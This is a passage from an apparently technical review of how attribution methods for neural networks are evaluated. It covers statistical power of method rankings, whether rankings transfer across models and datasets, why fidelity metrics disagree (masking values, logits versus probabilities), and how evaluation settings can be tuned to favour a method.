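*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) used these diagrams to compare 13 attribution methods for document-reading models. The researchers scored the methods with 17 metrics on eight datasets and four models (BERT, RoBERTa, LiLT and LayoutLMv3, all released by 2022). The models classified documents, labelled the words in forms and receipts, or answered questions about a page. For each metric, the researchers averaged each method's scores within each combination of dataset and model, then ranked the methods by those averages. After a significant Friedman test, they compared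 each pair of methods with a Wilcoxon test and applied Holm's correction.

Many of the differences were not significant:

- On a metric of whether attributions add up to the change in output, KernelSHAP ranked above Integrated Gradients, but the two were statistically indistinguishable.
- On sparseness, which measures how concentrated an attribution is, most methods were indistinguishable even though their average ranks were far apart.
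- On monotonicity and infidelity, all or nearly all the methods formed one group.

Saifullah and colleagues judged two of the metrics, monotonicity and infidelity, unsuitable for their setting. Monotonicity is 1 if the output rises at every step as features are added back to the input, and 0 otherwise. Small amounts of noise made it 0 in most cases. Infidelity scores were nearly the same for every method except the two based on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different parts of its input).

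The table shows the methods with the best average ranks in three groups of metrics.

| Metrics | Leading methods |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, Integrated Gradients |
| Complexity | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
| Robustness | attention rollout, raw attention, Integrated Gradients, occlusion |

Feature ablation removes one feature or group of features at a time. Raw attention uses the attention weights directly, and attention rollout combines them across layers. Saifullah and colleagues named occlusion, raw attention and Integrated Gradients as the most consistent methods overall, and preferred occlusion after also inspecting individual attributions. The gradient method, DeepLIFT and two other simple methods that pass signals back through the network ranked low on most metrics. Many differences between individual methods were not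 significant, so the broad division between strong and weak methods is more reliable than the exact order of the top methods.

These tests had few rows, one for each combination of dataset and model. Eight datasets and four models give at most 32 combinations, and document classification alone has 12. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, so Holm's first threshold is 0.05/78, or 0.00064. With 12 rows, the smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value is 0.00049, which occurs only when one method wins every time, so a method that beat another in 11 of the 12 combinations could not pass that threshold. Question answering had one dataset and so only four combinations, too few for the researchers to test any pair.

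The 32 combinations are not fully independent either, because each dataset appears four times, once per model. This could make the pooled tests somewhat too optimistic.

Unlike the resampling check, these tests compare methods across combinations of datasets and models, with each combination as a row. They can show whether one method tends to beat another across settings, but not whether the ranking for one model would hold on new documents from the same dataset. A researcher could test that by making each document a row. Three of the datasets had 1,000 documents for evaluation, which would give far more power than 12 or 32 rows, although the result would apply only to the dataset and model tested.

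### Language models as stand-ins for human evaluators

In a study from November 2026, 100 units were enough to recover most of a ranking. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could replace people in studies of how useful explanations are. They adapted five published human studies and ran them on 14 models that accept both text and images. In one of these studies, the models learned an unfamiliar rule from five examples and then answered 300 test questions. Some prompts added a causal explanation to each example, others added a changed version of the example with the opposite outcome, and a control prompt added nothing. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the explanation types with the ranking from the human study.

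They also measured how the models' rankings depended on sample size. For each model and study, they drew 10,000 bootstrap resamples at sizes from 1 to 300 units, where a unit was a test question, a block of related responses or a full run of a task, depending on the study. They then calculated the share of pairwise orders that matched the model's full-data ranking. Averaged over models and studies, this share rose from 93.4% at 100 units to 96.7% at 300.

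These figures do not transfer directly to attribution metrics. The recovery rate comes from resampling the same data that produced the original ranking, so the resampled results centre on the observed one. Four of the five studies also had fewer than 300 units, including one with 26 blocks, one with 77, and one with 100 runs for most models. Drawing 300 units from 26 blocks repeats each block about 11 or 12 times, which brings the resampled averages closer to the observed ones without adding new evidence.

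Suppose two explanation types are equally good and a study has 26 blocks. Under a normal approximation, the average recovery rate would be 85% for resamples of 100 and 91% for resamples of 300, but the observed order would hold on new data only half the time.

The gaps and the spread of scores also differ. Several of the studies compared only three conditions, which often differed clearly in the information they gave. Attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients and gradient times input can have much closer scores. One of the five studies measured whether the models were less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, and counted how often the direction of that correlation stayed the same, so it did not involve pairwise orders.

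An average over pairs can also be high when the winner is uncertain. In the worked example with A, B and C, sets of 100 inputs preserve 95% of pairwise orders on average, slightly more than the 93.4% in the study, but the wrong method ranks first in 16% of the sets.

Kenny and colleagues describe their result as a starting heuristic, not a validated sample-size requirement. Some models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B, needed many more units than the average. The ranking from Gemma 4 31B stabilized fastest, but its average correlation with the human rankings was 0.60, below the 0.65 average for all 14 models.

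## Whether a ranking carries over to other models and datasets

The ranking of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT reversed between ImageNet and MNIST in a 2022 study by Gevaert and colleagues. DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT won on most MNIST digits by almost every metric. The two methods were much closer on CIFAR-10. Gevaert and colleagues plotted a win rate only if a Wilcoxon test was significant at the 1% level, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

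DeepSHAP would probably win again on new ImageNet photographs, and DeepLIFT would probably win again on new digits. Each ranking is repeatable, but neither transfers to the other dataset, because the two datasets represent different populations. Adding a million photographs would make the ImageNet win rate more precise but would provide no information about digits.

Gevaert and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST, ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 for ImageNet, so either the images or the network could have caused the reversal. Below, "setting" means a combination of a dataset and a model.

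### Settings as the sample size

Suppose the true gap between two methods varies from setting to setting, with mean $\delta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A study that scores $n$ inputs in each of $S$ independent settings estimates $\delta$ with variance

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{Sn}$$

where $\sigma_D$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences within a setting. More inputs shrink only the second term. The table assumes $\tau = 0.05$ and $\sigma_D = 0.20$.

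| Settings | Inputs per setting | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.009 |

If the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 0.02, the method that is better on average is worse in 34% of settings. Detecting that mean gap with 80% power takes about 50 settings, even with unlimited inputs in each.

The formula also assumes that the settings are a random sample of those that matter. Researchers usually pick well-known datasets and freely available models, so benchmark results may be weak evidence about other data, such as a hospital's own scanner images.

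### Meta-Rank

In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) used the Meta-Rank benchmark to test whether rankings carry over to other models and datasets. The benchmark covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional architectures and four datasets (satellite images, food, ImageNet and photographs of places). They used 13 of the possible model-dataset pairs and removed pixels in both MoRF and LeRF order for each pair, which gives 26 test cases.

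For three of the architectures and three of the datasets, they calculated rank correlations between test cases that differed in one respect. They called a correlation above 0.8 strong.

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

If every neighbouring pair in a ranking of eight methods swaps places (first with second, third with fourth and so on), the correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.90. If instead one method moves from first place to fifth, the correlation is 0.76. Most of these comparisons therefore involved more than swaps between neighbours. For example, Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that passes back only positive signals, did very well for the VGG-19 network on ImageNet but came third from last for the same network on the food dataset.

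Rankings changed much less during a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved checkpoints (copies of the network) of a ResNet-18 after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the satellite images. In each removal order, the final ranking was almost the same as those at 100 and 150 passes, and differed only slightly more from the one at 50. Checkpoints from one run are closely related, so counting these four as separate models would exaggerate the evidence that rankings carry over to other models.

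Changing how the metric fills in removed pixels did not solve the problem. With ROAD, which was designed to make MoRF and LeRF rankings agree, none of the correlations among four test cases was strong.

### How Meta-Rank combines the rankings

Meta-Rank turns the 26 rankings into one score per method:

1. For each pair of methods $p$ and $q$, find the share $P_{pq}$ of test cases in which $p$ ranks above $q$.
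2. Convert the share to log-odds, $\log\big(P_{pq}/(1-P_{pq})\big)$. Winning 13 of 26 cases gives 0 and winning 20 gives 1.20.
3. Find scores $\kappa$ such that each difference $\kappa_p - \kappa_q$ matches the log-odds for that pair.

Eight methods give 28 equations, which usually have no exact solution. If the scores add up to zero, as the published ones do, a least-squares fit makes each method's score the sum of its log-odds against the other seven, divided by eight. A method that beats another in every case has infinite log-odds against it, so the calculation needs a cap or a similar correction.

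Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The plain gradient method and three others scored between −0.05 and −0.97. Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, came last with −3.97.

The gap of 0.25 between the top two methods corresponds to winning about 56% of test cases, or roughly 15 of 26. A sign test on 15 wins out of 26 gives a p-value of 0.56, so the two methods are effectively tied. Even this test overstates the evidence for a difference, because the 26 cases are not independent. Each pair of model and dataset appears twice, once per removal order. Ten of the 26 cases use satellite images, which gives that dataset more weight than any other.

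### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Meta-Rank includes only convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers instead split the image into patches and combine information across them with attention. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers or transformer hybrids. It uses the same 1,000 ImageNet images for every model, so it tests transfer between models but not between datasets.

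Their main transfer result uses the pointing game, a localisation metric that counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box around the object. They ran eleven attribution methods on every network. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a simplified "linear" form of attention.

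Nishankar and colleagues conclude that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. Their published scores point to a narrower problem. Recalculating the correlations by group gives:

| Networks compared | Pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with the five transformers other than EfficientViT | 5 | 0.66 |
| Those five transformers with one another | 10 | 0.61 |
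| All six of these networks with the two EfficientViT networks | 12 | −0.02 |
| The two EfficientViT networks with each other | 1 | 0.67 |

ResNet-50's ranking agreed with the five transformers' rankings about as well as those rankings agreed with one another. EfficientViT's rankings differed sharply from all the others, largely because of two methods. Grad-CAM hit the box on 98% of images for ResNet-50 but only 55% for EfficientViT-B2, where a random pixel would score about 60%. Its variant Grad-CAM++ fell from 97% to 56%. Without these two methods, the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the average over all 28 pairs of networks rises from 0.35 to 0.60.

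Some of the remaining disagreement may be sampling noise. If the rankings in two settings have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, the measured correlation is roughly

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

so two settings with identical true rankings and reliabilities of 0.70 would show a correlation of only 0.70. On MobileViT-v2, nine of the eleven methods scored between 0.88 and 0.92, which leaves their order close to arbitrary. In the columns for four of the networks, 43 of the 44 scores are also even hundredths, the pattern that 50 images would produce. If those scores do come from 50 images, a score of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.04 instead of the 0.01 expected from 1,000. A transfer study should therefore report the correlation between two sample sets from the same setting as well, because that is the most agreement it could expect between settings.

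Nishankar and colleagues also ran a Friedman test for each metric, with the eight networks as its rows. In the follow-up test, two methods differ significantly only if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For $k = 11$ methods and $N = 8$ networks, $q$ is 3.22 and the critical difference is 5.34 places, nearly half the length of the ranking. The number of images does not appear in the formula. Halving the critical difference would take 32 networks, and reducing it to one place would take about 230.

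Fidelity correlation scores did not differ significantly between the attribution methods (p = 0.57), so they gave no ranking to test on other models or datasets. The metric used only 20 random subsets of pixels per image. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 between images, about what chance alone would produce with 20 subsets.

The study includes only one convolutional network. The networks it compares range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between them may come partly from size rather than architecture.

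### Stability as a property of the model and method together

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in their position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that nobody can call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They define stability as how little a heatmap changes when fine-tuning adapts the network to its task. They measured the overlap between the regions highlighted before and after fine-tuning, dividing the shared area by the combined area. The test used 2,430 chest X-rays that three networks classified correctly at both stages.

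| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.134 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.009 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.136 |

InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, while DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. Changing the method lowers overlap far more for InceptionV3 than for DenseNet201, which supports the claim that stability depends on the pair of model and method.

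The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The averages give rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis counts for 53% of each score although it makes up 4% of the test images. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is 0.078 in the table but only 0.019 in the paper's significance tests, which apparently leave out the weights. InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 keep the same order under both methods in four of the five classes and switch places only for pneumonia.

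The table also ranks models, but someone choosing an attribution method needs to rank methods. LayerCAM has the higher overlap on all three networks, so the order of the methods does not reverse. A score can therefore depend on the pair without changing which method ranks higher.

The architecture benchmark supports the claim more strongly, although it measures robustness to small input changes instead of fine-tuning. On 100 images, the median max-sensitivity (lower is better) of Grad-CAM++ was 0.19 for ResNet-50 and 2.03 for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. For Grad-CAM, the medians were 0.26 and 0.24, respectively. Grad-CAM++ was therefore more robust than Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 but less robust on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to a ratio in the Grad-CAM++ formula whose denominator can approach zero when attention links every part of the image.

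*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) similarly treats fidelity as a property of an explanation and a model together. The Meta-Rank results fit this view, since fidelity rankings changed with the architecture. They also suggest a limit to it, because checkpoints from one training run are technically different models but gave nearly the same ranking.

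### A general ranking or a ranking for one setting

One way to handle this variation is to average over it. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built the LATEC benchmark, which has 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and three types of input (images, 3D scans and point clouds). For each type of input, they used three datasets and three architectures. For each metric, they took each method's median standardised score on every combination of dataset and model, averaged those medians, and ranked the methods. They argue that this makes a ranking less sensitive to any one dataset or architecture.

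Standardising the scores matters because raw scores from different models are not comparable. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) points out that deletion scores depend on a model's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy). A model whose confidence falls steeply under any masking can get better deletion scores without better attributions, and its scores could then dominate a plain average.

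A general ranking is the right target for someone choosing a software library's default method, because they cannot know which models people will use. It can also rule out weak methods such as Deconvolution. Its Meta-Rank score is 3.0 below that of the next-lowest method, which corresponds to losing to that method in about 95% of test cases.

Most users have one model and one kind of data, so the method that ranks higher on average can be the worse one for them. Gradient times input leads DeepLIFT by 1.24 on Meta-Rank, which corresponds to ranking higher in about 78% of test cases. Someone who follows the leaderboard would therefore pick the worse of the two in about 22% of similar settings. Averaging over ImageNet and MNIST could also produce a near tie between DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT even though each dataset has a clear winner.

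*Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) combines ranks as LATEC does, but calculates them from its own clinical test set rather than reusing LATEC's results. Gevaert and colleagues likewise advise measuring the methods again for each use case.

This is usually practical. A general ranking may require tests in dozens of settings, but a comparison in one setting needs only enough inputs to separate the leading methods, often a few hundred. The user can shortlist methods from published benchmarks, preferably using results on a similar architecture. The user should repeat the comparison after changing the architecture or the type of data. A smaller check may be enough after further training of the same model, though the detailed evidence for this comes from one ResNet-18 network on satellite images.

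## Why fidelity metrics rank the same methods differently

Two fidelity metrics can rank the same attribution methods in opposite orders, even when the model and the evaluation inputs stay the same. The argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Fidelity means that an attribution reflects the model's behaviour.
2. To measure it, a metric must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each one, and how to combine those judgements into a score.
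3. The definition of fidelity leaves these choices open, and different choices can reverse a ranking.
4. A fidelity score therefore ranks methods only under the choices built into its metric.

Shanklin and colleagues developed this argument in their 2026 paper. It depends mostly on step 3, which needs evidence that reversals are possible and that they happen in practice.

### Three choices in every fidelity metric

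Shanklin and colleagues write the fidelity of an explanation $e$ as

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

- $\nu$ is the set of comparisons $\omega$, each of which pairs the original input with an altered one.
- $\ell$ is the assessment, which defines a good response from the model.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation, usually a mean and sometimes a correlation.

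Eight published metrics can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They fall into three groups. Some, such as infidelity, check whether attributions predict the size of changes in the output. Others, such as comprehensiveness, check whether disturbing the top features changes the output. The rest, such as sufficiency, check whether the top features are enough to keep the output high.

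With $I$ for the random perturbation and $\phi$ for the attributions, the formula for infidelity, introduced earlier, is:

$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The other two metrics use only the set $S$ of top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when $S$ is masked, and sufficiency is the drop when everything except $S$ is masked:

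$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f\big(x_{[S]}\big), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f\big(x_{[\text{not } S]}\big)$$

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model needed the features. Low sufficiency is good, because those features alone nearly reproduce the output.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Good response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random perturbations | drop matches the prediction | mean |
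| Fidelity correlation | random subsets masked | drop rises with summed attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | top features masked | large drop | one comparison |
| AOPC, MoRF | top features masked, in growing sets | large drop | mean |
| Sufficiency | all but the top features masked | small drop | one comparison |

The same name can refer to different metrics. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses "(in)fidelity" for a metric that removes words in order of attribution until the prediction changes. It also points out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency either remove a word entirely or keep it, so they ignore the relative importance of the selected words.

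### A reversal in a model with three features

Take the model

$$f(x) = 0.7\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.2\,x_3$$

with all three features equal to 1 and a masking value of 0. The output is 0.9. Suppose one method ranks feature 1 first and another ranks feature 3 first, and the metrics use only the top feature.

| Top feature | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
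|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Sufficiency ranks feature 1 above feature 3, and comprehensiveness does the reverse. Feature 1 can produce most of the output by itself, but removing it changes little because feature 2 has the same effect. Feature 3 adds little, but no other feature can replace it.

The ranking also depends on how many features are selected. With one feature, comprehensiveness is higher for feature 3 than for feature 1, but with two, it is higher for features 1 and 2 (0.7) than for features 1 and 3 (0.2). Sufficiency again gives the opposite ranking, with scores of 0.2 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

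Even infidelity alone can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on the perturbations used. For this model, the Shapley values are (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), and the drops from masking each feature alone are (0, 0, 0.2). If the perturbations mask one feature at a time, infidelity is 0.082 for the Shapley values and 0 for the single-feature drops. If they mask two at a time, it is still 0.082 for the Shapley values but 0.163 for the single-feature drops.

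Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict only when features interact. If the output were a sum of separate feature effects, masking a set would remove exactly what keeping only that set preserves, and the two metrics would always agree. In real models, features usually interact. For example, neighbouring pixels often carry the same information, as features 1 and 2 do here.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three metrics can conflict on a single input. Their model has four features and its output never falls when a feature is added, so the conflict doesn't require unusual behaviour. Infidelity masks one feature at a time, while the other metrics use the top two features.

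| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different method scores best on each metric. However, the proof concerns one input, while a comparison of methods averages over many. Conflicts on some inputs could cancel out in the average, so only experiments can show whether whole rankings reverse.

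### MoRF and LeRF on 10,000 photographs

Rankings reversed between the two masking orders in a 2019 CIFAR-10 study by Tomsett and colleagues, which scored four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. With the dataset mean as the masking value, gradient times input ranked first on AOPC when the most relevant pixels were masked first (MoRF). It ranked last when the least relevant pixels were masked first (LeRF), while deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which ignores the model, did best.

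Tomsett and colleagues suggest that masking with the mean colour gave edge-like attributions better scores in LeRF order. These attributions give plain areas of colour the lowest relevance, and replacing those areas with the mean colour removes little information. For the same attributions, MoRF order masks the edges first. Setting an edge's pixels to the mean colour changes its contrast but leaves it visible, so the output falls less than it should. Negative attributions, which did badly in LeRF order when the network was very confident, also contributed.

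Another likely reason is that the metric removed at most 100 of the 1,024 pixels, so MoRF order tested only the top tenth of each ranking and LeRF order only the bottom tenth. A method can rank the pixels at one end well and those at the other end badly, even for a model without interactions.

The study also measured the rank correlation between MoRF and LeRF scores across images, separately for each method:

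| Method | Correlation across images |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 0.77 |
| Gradient times input | 0.53 |
| Gradient method | 0.28 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 0.16 |
| Edge detector | 0.11 |

The correlation of 0.77 indicates strong disagreement, because a high AOPC is good in MoRF order and bad in LeRF order. Images with better MoRF scores therefore tend to have worse LeRF scores. One possible cause is that the output collapses on some images whichever pixels the metric removes. These correlations compare images within one method, so they don't measure whether two metrics rank the methods alike. The reversal of the average scores is the direct evidence that the metrics rank the methods differently.

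MoRF scores had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with scores from the single-pixel fidelity correlation metric, although noise in the single-pixel scores probably lowered these values. Even MoRF scores computed with different masking values (the dataset mean and random colours) had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 with each other.

### When metrics agree

Some fidelity metrics agree much better. In DocXEval, the 2026 comparison of methods for document-reading models, Saifullah and colleagues calculated rank correlations between metrics across all their datasets, models and methods. They found strong correlations among five metrics:

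- AOPC
- the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves
- sufficiency
- fidelity correlation
- faithfulness estimate, which correlates attributions with drops in output as features are removed in order.

Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with these metrics, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with them, but both had failed to separate most of the methods, so this is little evidence that they rank the methods differently.

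Several features of the study made its metrics more likely to rank methods similarly. The metrics used the same masking values and the same groups of features (whole words and image patches). Several of the 13 methods did badly on most metrics, and a clear division between strong and weak methods raises the correlation between metrics even if they rank the best methods differently.

The metrics used the same masking values as the attribution methods. This may partly explain why occlusion and feature ablation, which mask features much as many fidelity metrics do, ranked near the top on fidelity.

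How researchers pool their results also affects how much the metrics appear to agree. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) proposed a metric that adds up an explanation's feature effects to rebuild the model's predictions and checks the match on unseen data. They compared it with established metrics on SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve for each feature. The comparison covered 13 real tabular datasets, four types of model and 20 train-test splits, for a total of 1,040 combinations.

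| Metric compared with the new one | Correlation, all results pooled | Average correlation within a combination |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Fidelity correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Pooling mixes differences between methods with differences between datasets. Infidelity is measured in squared units of the output, so it varies with the scale of the predictions, which probably explains its low pooled correlation. The correlations within a combination are more relevant to someone choosing a method for one model. With four methods, moving the top method to third place gives a correlation of 0.40, so metrics with correlations of 0.43 and 0.45 can still often disagree about which method is best.

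### Masking values

Masking measures a pixel's effect relative to the masking value, so the effect can change when that value does. Suppose a model's output is the brightness of one pixel (0.9) minus that of another (0.1), which gives 0.8. With black (0) as the masking value, masking the bright pixel lowers the output by 0.9, while masking the dark pixel raises it by 0.1. With white (1), the two effects swap. Both results correctly describe the model, but the attribution with the higher comprehensiveness is the one that ranks the bright pixel first with black masking and the one that ranks the dark pixel first with white masking.

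Picard and colleagues give theoretical reasons for this dependence and find it in insertion as well as deletion. In the CIFAR-10 study, using random colours instead of the dataset mean moved DeepSHAP ahead of gradient times input in the MoRF ranking and broke a tie between the gradient method and deep Taylor decomposition. The LeRF ranking did not change.

Saifullah and colleagues chose their masking values by replacing 10%, 25%, 40% and 80% of the features at random with each candidate value and measuring how far the model's performance dropped. They chose the values with the smallest average drop, reasoning that every candidate removes the information, so any extra drop probably comes from unnatural inputs. For the model LayoutLMv3, these values included the mean image for pictures and a special mask token for text. However, a candidate could also cause a small drop because it leaves some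 of the information in place.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, notes that these metrics also depend on how many pixels they change at a time and whether they track the model's confidence in the predicted class or the true class. The second choice matters whenever the model is wrong. A feature that caused the mistake supports the predicted class, but removing it may raise confidence in the true class.

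### Logits and probabilities

A classifier's logit for a class can fall without changing that class's probability, because the probability also depends on the other logits. Suppose a model gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 1, so the probability of "cat" is 0.95. Method A's top feature is fur, which supports both classes, while method B's is ear shape, which separates them.

| Masked feature | Cat logit | Dog logit | Drop in cat logit | Cat probability |
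|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | – | 0.95 |
| fur (method A) | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| ears (method B) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |

A's feature matters more than B's when measured by the logit, but it has no effect on the probability, while B's has a large one. According to the documentation for Xplique by deel-ai, explaining a logit explains the class itself, while explaining a probability explains why the model chose this class rather than another. The documentation reports no consensus on which to use in metrics. Xplique leaves the model's output unchanged by default, so it scores a model that outputs logits on logits unless the user adds a conversion.

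*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) argues against logits for pixel-removal tests. A classifier's logits can be read as defining a probability density over images for each class, with $\log p(x \mid \text{class } i)$ equal to $f_i(x)$ plus a constant. The change in logit after a perturbation $v$ is then

$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) = \log\frac{p(x+v \mid \text{class } i)}{p(x \mid \text{class } i)}$$

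On this reading, the test measures whether the masked image is about as likely as the original under the model's implicit density, not whether the removed pixels mattered to the classification. The paper recommends tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

Random forests and similar models can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so researchers who use log-odds have to cap them. Selbæk and Hammer found that the cap could dominate the results. On one dataset, where 60% of predictions were at the limits, the share of the model's variance that a sum of feature effects can explain came out as −2.11. They therefore used probabilities, although they consider log-odds arguably better in principle.

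### Choosing settings to produce a winner

A researcher who knows how much these settings matter could pick the ones that favour a preferred method. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far this could go. They compared the gradient method, KernelSHAP and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time). Their metric removed pixels in MoRF order and measured the area under the output curve, so lower scores are better. Changing only the masking value was enough to change the winner on 1,000 MNIST digits:

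| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient method | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched combinations of three masking values, three sizes of pixel group, and attributions with or without normalisation. All these options were common in published work. For each method, the search looked for the settings that most improved its score relative to the others. On 500 chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, every method could be made to win:

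| Settings | LRP | Gradient method | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Tuned for LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Tuned for the gradient method | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Tuned for KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the metric appears to add up the output over all removal steps, so smaller pixel groups mean more steps and higher scores. The gaps of about 0.4 between the gradient method and KernelSHAP may not hold on new images either. Tuning had less effect on 100 ImageNet photographs, where the gradient method came first with the default settings and after all three searches.

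As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the $M$ methods from 0 (best) to $M-1$ under every setting in an agreed set $A$, then averages:

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\text{rank}_m(a)}{M}$$

With three methods, a randomly ranked method would average 0.33. Across the four datasets, LRP and KernelSHAP were nearly tied, averaging 0.29 and 0.31, while the gradient method averaged 0.41. Some of the published ranks don't match the published scores. On FashionMNIST, for example, LRP is ranked second under every setting but has the worst score under the default one.

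Averaging across settings makes it harder to manipulate a result through a single setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. Two of the three masking values in this study were types of noise, so noise had twice the weight of blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Evaluating every combination also takes a lot of computation.

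Averaging across settings can hide a useful pattern, such as one method ranking first under noise and another under blur. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. Researchers can apply the same approach to settings by fixing them before seeing any scores, then publishing the ranking under each one as well as the average.

### Whether the disagreement is sampling noise

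Metrics can disagree for reasons other than too few evaluation inputs. Sampling noise can't explain the disagreement in the three-feature example, which involves no sampling, and it is unlikely to explain the reversal on CIFAR-10, where the confidence intervals were very narrow.

The MNIST reversal is also too large to be sampling error. With the default groups of 28 pixels, a digit has 28 removal steps, so its score should lie between 0 and 28. The difference between two such scores can't have a standard deviation above 28, so the standard error for 1,000 images is at most 0.89. LRP trailed the gradient method by 4.96 under noise and led it by 3.65 under blur, and both gaps are more than four times that limit.

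Noise explains some low correlations between metrics, and the earlier formula for rankings from different settings also applies here. A measured correlation of 0.45 implies a true correlation of 0.50 if both rankings have a reliability of 0.90, so noise accounts for little of the disagreement. If both reliabilities are 0.50, the same measured correlation implies a true one of 0.90, and noise accounts for most of the disagreement. Computing each metric on a second sample set shows which case applies.

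Shanklin and colleagues separate measurement error from differences in what metrics are meant to measure. Two programs that estimate the same infidelity score from different random perturbations should converge as the number of draws grows. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different things, so their scores have no common value to converge on. Differences caused by the choice of masking value can be of either kind. If the aim is to remove a pixel's information, blur and the mean colour are both imperfect ways to do it, and any disagreement between them is measurement error. But the approved applicant's values help define what the metric measures when the aim is to compare a loan applicant with an approved one.

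### How far a use case narrows the choice

Another objection is that the intended use of an attribution determines one correct metric. Shanklin and colleagues test this idea on adverse action notices. US law requires lenders who refuse credit to state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is a fidelity requirement with a clear purpose and detailed guidance.

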